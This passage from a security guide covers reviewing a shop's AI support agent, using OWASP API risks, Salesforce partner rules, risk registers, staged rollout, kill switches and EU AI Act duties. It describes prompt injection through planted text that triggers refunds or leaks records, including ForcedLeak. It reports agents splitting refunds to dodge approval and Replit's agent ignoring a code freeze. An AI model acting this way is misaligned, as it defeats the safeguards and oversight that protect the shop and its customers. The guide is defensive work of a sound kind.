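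Other rules suit the shop less well. Salesforce wants an agent to ask the user to confirm before it changes data or sends an email on the user's behalf. That helps when an assistant has misunderstood an employee. But a customer who wants a refund for a working kettle will confirm the refund, so the shop needs confirmation from someone who would bear the loss.

Salesforce also tells partners not to log prompts or agents' responses and offers its own event logs instead, but David C suggests that a system's operator may need to log the model's full input and output. The difference makes sense because a partner's log would be one more copy of its clients' private data, while the shop can't investigate a wrong refund without a record of the model's input.

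The programme is least precise about prompt injection. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* requires prompts to guard against it and calls mitigation an evolving area, but doesn't set a maximum attack success rate for passing. Two reasonable reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a prompt is guarded well enough, whereas a test of an order lookup shows whether it returns another customer's order.

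Salesforce describes its review as time-limited, treats its findings as examples of what the submitting company must fix, and does not guarantee that approved products are secure. A customer that installs one still has to test it with its own data and permissions.

### OWASP's API list, applied to an agent

OWASP publishes a separate Top 10 for API security. The most recent edition, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*, dates from June 2023. Readers can easily confuse it with the OWASP Top 10:2025, which is the general list, as the API security newsletter *Issue 284* points out.

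All ten risks that freeCodeCamp's *OWASP API Security Top 10* lists have a counterpart in the shop's agent, but the usual API fix doesn't always work for the agent.

| API entry | Failure in an API | Failure in the shop's agent | Does the usual fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken object-level authorization | It returns a record the caller has no right to see | The lookup tool returns another customer's order | Yes, in the order system |
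| 2. Broken authentication | An attacker poses as another user | Someone forges a customer's email address or copies the agent's key | Yes |
| 3. Broken object property-level authorization | It reveals or changes a field the caller has no right to | The order record includes the customer's fraud flag | Partly, as the model may send a permitted field to the wrong person |
| 4. Unrestricted resource consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | The agent and an automatic reply email each other all night | Partly, as a limit on requests doesn't limit tokens |
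| 5. Broken function-level authorization | An ordinary user reaches an administrator's function | A customer gets the agent to create a discount code | Yes |
| 6. Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | Someone automates a permitted action on a harmful scale | One person claims refunds from 30 accounts | Partly |
| 7. Server-side request forgery | The server opens an address that an attacker supplied | The agent opens a link from an email, perhaps to an internal system | Yes, with a fixed list of pages |
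| 8. Security misconfiguration | Settings leave something open | A tool server requires no login | Yes |
| 9. Improper inventory management | An old version keeps running unnoticed | Nobody remembers a tool from last year's Christmas rush | Yes, with a longer inventory |
| 10. Unsafe consumption of APIs | The software trusts data from another company's API | The model trusts a supplier's page or a tool's description | Only for data in a fixed format |

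The authorization entries carry over best. For the first, *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* advises considering an authorization check in every function that uses an ID from the user to fetch data. In the agent, the order number passes through a model before reaching the database, but the database needs the same check.

The sixth entry is harder to apply. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows?* notes that this kind of abuse uses only actions the system permits. *API 06:2023 — Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* suggests looking for signs that the caller isn't human, such as transactions completed faster than a person could manage. That test is useless on the payment software's records, because the agent makes every refund at machine speed, including refunds for honest claims. The shop has to look for patterns in the claims instead.

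For the last entry, the usual remedy is to clean up outside data before using it, because developers tend to trust it too much, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Updates Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023). The shop can check that a delivery date is a date, but a format check won't remove a hostile paragraph from a supplier's page, because the paragraph is valid text.

A team that relied on the API list alone would also miss some of an agent's main risks. The 2023 edition no longer has a separate category for injection, which Invicti's *What's missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* calls the edition's most surprising change. It also dropped insufficient logging and monitoring, according to *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a history of the list. None of the ten entries covers an agent that misreads an honest customer's email. The list doesn't replace the foundation's other Top 10s,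 according to OWASP's release notes, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. The shop can use the API list to review the tools and the two AI lists to review the rest.

### Where the comparison fails

An API accepts requests in a fixed format, so the shop's API can reject an order number with letters in it before any other code runs. An email has no such format, and a customer might reasonably identify an order by writing "it's the same kettle I bought my sister in March." Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't help much because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword the same command in endless ways.

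An API also normally responds to the same request in the same way until someone changes the code or the data. A penetration tester can write down the request that broke it, and the developer can send that request again to check the fix. An agent may respond differently to the same request, so a single retry can be misleading. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and the developer's fix does nothing. One retry will still fail 70% of the time, and the fix will seem to work. Nine failures in a row are better evidence, because a useless fix would produce them only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04).

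Even a fix that works seldom closes the whole class of attack. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. In 2025, researchers found that planted text could make Salesforce's agents leak customer records, a flaw known as ForcedLeak. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes how Salesforce responded by restricting the agents to a list of approved web addresses. This is worth doing because it blocks one way for data to leak, but it doesn't stop planted text from steering the model. A similar list wouldn't stop the shop's agent from emailing the data to someone.

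Calls that are valid one at a time can be harmful together, like the refunds of $200 and $60 on one coffee machine. APIs have this problem too, but someone has to work out the sequence and program it, whereas an agent may come up with it while trying to help.

A supplier can also change the model after the review. Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with Salesforce's products, warns that an update can make an agent misbehave even though its owner changed nothing. It recommends regularly running a standard set of tests and comparing the results with a baseline. When ordinary software changes, a developer can often keep the old version and read what is different in the new one, but no one can tell how a new model will handle refunds by reading its parameters.

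Finally, a penetration test checks for ways to break into a system, but nobody broke into PocketOS. In an agent, the model makes many of the decisions that readable code or the person sending the request would make in an ordinary API. The agent can therefore cause harm even when everyone involved is honest and every part of the system is working.

### Does an agent need its own specialists?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise companies to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They argue that access control, monitoring and incident response still apply because agents run on ordinary hardware and networks. The incidents largely support this view. An access token at PocketOS had far more power than its owner realized, and development and live data shared a database at Replit. A security engineer could have caught both problems without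 knowing about prompt injection.

But the same engineer might badly misjudge other risks. David C has noticed that many colleagues with web security experience assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection, which could lead them to expect a complete fix. Microsoft (2026) argues that traditional threat models don't account for attacks such as prompt injection and malicious tools. It adds that AI risks often start in business processes and user interface design, which security reviewers used to leave to others. Both sources report practitioners' observations, and Microsoft sells security products, so neither shows how often ordinary reviews fail.

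The two positions are closer than they sound. Microsoft added AI guidance to its existing Secure Development Lifecycle, including guidance on agent identities, memory protection and shutdown mechanisms. The agencies concede that examining an agent one component at a time isn't enough and that current tests can miss critical problems.

A single review with several kinds of reviewer seems best. If the shop ran two separate reviews, the security team might assume that the model will refuse to look up other people's orders, while the AI team assumes that the order system will block the lookup. The shop needs a security engineer to test the tools, someone with experience of attacking agents, and a support manager who knows what customers lie about. It can hire the agent tester for a week or two and already employs the support manager.

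### A risk register for the shop

A risk register lists what could go wrong, what the company knows about it and who has decided what to do. The test results below are invented, but they use the shop's earlier figures.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives a batch of order histories | Very high, can't be undone | Unknown | A test script with the agent's key got 4,000 records | Head of engineering | Block |
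| Planted text triggers a refund | Up to $200 each | Attempts are likely | Red teamers got two refunds in five days | Payments manager | Fix |
| The agent splits a refund to avoid approval | Low cost, but it defeats a safeguard | 3 in 50 runs | Coffee machine test | Payments manager | Fix |
| A customer learns of her fraud flag | Medium, can't be undone | 4 in 200 runs | Test refunds for flagged customers | Data protection lead | Fix |
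| The agent pays a wrong refund by mistake | About $45 each | 20 a month, perhaps 40 | 6 failures in 3,000 past emails | Support manager | Accept |
| A customer lies about a working kettle | About $45 each | 30 a month | Past claims | Support manager | Accept |
| A loop runs up the model bill | At most $50 a day | Rare | The spending cap stopped a test loop | Head of engineering | Accept |

"Block" means the agent can't handle any real email until the problem is gone. "Fix" means the agent can write drafts for staff but can't use the affected ability on its own. "Accept" means the owner tolerates the risk under the existing limits.

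The mass leak blocks release even though nobody knows how likely it is, because the script showed that one successful attack could expose thousands of people, and the fix takes little work. The shop can lift the block once it has restricted the lookup tool and the script can no longer get anyone else's orders.

The two accepted refund risks cost about $2,250 a month, of which $1,350 comes from false claims. The shop probably lost much of that $1,350 before it had an agent, and staff paid some wrong refunds too. The shop should look up those earlier losses and compare them with the agent's before it decides.

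The agencies advise companies to write down who owns each risk and who is legally accountable. An owner needs the authority to stop the release. If the company judges its support manager by how quickly she clears the inbox, she has a reason to accept too much risk, so someone outside her team should also sign off.

### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the shop's original design. One objection is that the most valuable tasks usually involve money or private records.

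David C mentions a strict rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The shop's agent therefore couldn't issue a refund while handling a customer's email, because customers can't issue refunds. The Record, a cyber security news site, reports that the person who proposed this safeguard acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

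The shop could limit the agent to simple emails and still save most of the staff time. Suppose staff spend four minutes on each of the 10,000 monthly emails, or 667 hours in total, and 7,000 of the emails only ask about deliveries or the returns policy. An agent that answers only those 7,000 saves 467 hours, or 70%. It still handles private data, so the agencies might consider the task sensitive. But if its lookup tool returns only the sender's orders, a mistake would usually affect one customer.

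Other agents would lose much more. An agent that repairs software, for example, loses most of its benefit if a person must make every change. The company has to weigh that loss against the damage the worst change could do and how quickly someone could reverse it. David C advises that a system may be a bad use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The agencies also ask companies to consider whether they need an agent for a repetitive task. The shop could instead put a tracking link in every order confirmation, which might prevent many of the 7,000 emails. Attackers can't manipulate a link with written instructions, as they might an agent.

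The agencies' advice works better for the shop as a starting point than as a permanent ban. The agent can start with delivery questions and take on small refunds later if evidence from its first months supports that.

### Legal duties in late 2026

A company can't list a breach of the law as an accepted risk in its risk register, so it should check its legal duties before anyone signs off. For a shop in the European Union, the main new law is the AI Act, which distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use one. A shop that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is probably both.

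- **Disclosure.** People must be able to know that they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that this duty falls on providers of systems that interact directly with people, including AI agents. Most of the Act's rules, and the authorities' powers to enforce them, have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). A sentence at the top of each email should be enough for the shop.
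- **Marking.** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market before August 2, so the grace period is over. The shop should ask its model provider how it marks text.
- **High-risk uses.** Stricter duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from December 2, 2027, after a delay of 16 months (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Customer support isn't among the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. If the shop let its agent decide who may pay in instalments, it could fall under credit scoring.

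Data protection, consumer and contract law also apply, whether an employee or an agent made the mistake. Outside the EU, the shop has to check local law, and the AI Act can also cover foreign companies that serve customers in the EU.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Developers often send a new version of an API a small share of requests and go back to the old version if errors rise. An agent's release should also limit what the agent can do. The agencies recommend increasing its access and autonomy step by step, and reducing them after failures.

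| Stage | What the agent does alone | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes drafts that nobody sends | Answer every email and compare their answers with the drafts |
| 2 | Writes drafts of replies and proposes refunds | Approve or correct each one |
| 3 | Answers delivery questions for 5% of customers | Handle everything else and read a sample of the agent's answers |
| 4 | Answers delivery questions for everyone and pays refunds up to $60 | Decide larger or unusual refunds |

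The shop should write down in advance what would allow the agent to move on and what would send it back. Otherwise, a team that has worked on the agent for months will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The shop should also choose the 5% of customers at random, because if staff pick the easy ones, the results will be a poor guide to how the agent handles the others.

A small stage finds only common problems. If the agent handles 500 emails in a month and gets 0.2% wrong, there is a 37% chance of a month without an error. To detect rare errors, the shop has to run the stage longer or include more customers.

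Someone also has to look for the agent's errors, because monitoring software may not detect them. A failing API often returns an error code that the software can count within minutes, but when the agent refunds the wrong customer, the payment software reports a success. The shop should therefore have staff read random cases at every stage, as well as those that trigger an alert.

### The power to switch it off

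The order system, payment software and mail server should each be able to reject the agent's key, because an agent may not stop when told to. Replit's agent, for example, ignored a code freeze. Separate controls also let the shop turn off refunds while the agent keeps answering delivery questions.

The person on duty overnight must have the authority to switch the agent off without calling a manager. Before release, the team should practice in the sandbox by switching the agent off halfway through a refund. They can then check that held payments and emails stay held, new mail goes to staff, and someone can tell which cases the agent left unfinished.

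The agencies also recommend being able to return to an earlier version that behaved well. For the shop's agent, that means keeping the old instructions and tool settings, and making sure the provider still offers the old model. If the agent has a memory, restoring the instructions won't remove a hostile note stored there, so the shop also needs a clean copy of the memory.

The shop also needs people to take over. Ten thousand emails a month is about 330 a day. At four minutes each, that is 22 hours of work a day, or roughly three full-time employees. If the shop has let its support team go, it will find it very hard to leave the agent off for more than a day or two, regardless of its written procedure.

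### Which changes need a new review?

When a company fails a Salesforce review and fixes its code, Salesforce requires a new review. Applying that rule to every change to the shop's agent would be impractical, since someone may adjust its instructions every week. The shop can instead repeat only the parts of the review that a change affects.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, permission or data source | The whole review, starting with the data-flow diagram |
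| A new way for outsiders to reach the agent, such as a public chat window | Threat model, access tests and red teaming |
| A new model | All tests of the agent's behavior, including red teaming |
| A higher refund limit | Abuse tests and the risk register |
| New wording in the instructions | The standard tests, plus new cases for the changed rule |
| A serious mistake or near miss | Tests for that failure, in every tool where it could occur |
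| No known change | The standard tests, every week |

Tests of the order system remain valid when the model changes, because they never involved the model.

The weekly run is meant to catch changes that the provider didn't announce. It needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. If the agent normally fails 2 of 200 cases and this week fails 5, chance could easily explain the difference, and the shop should run more cases before concluding that the model changed. If it fails 20, someone should switch off the affected ability before investigating.

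Small changes can also add up to an agent that nobody would have approved as a whole. The sign-off should expire, perhaps after six months, even if each change went through its own tests. To renew it, someone who didn't build the agent should draw a new map of who can write to it, what it can read and what it can change, and compare it with the one from the first review.
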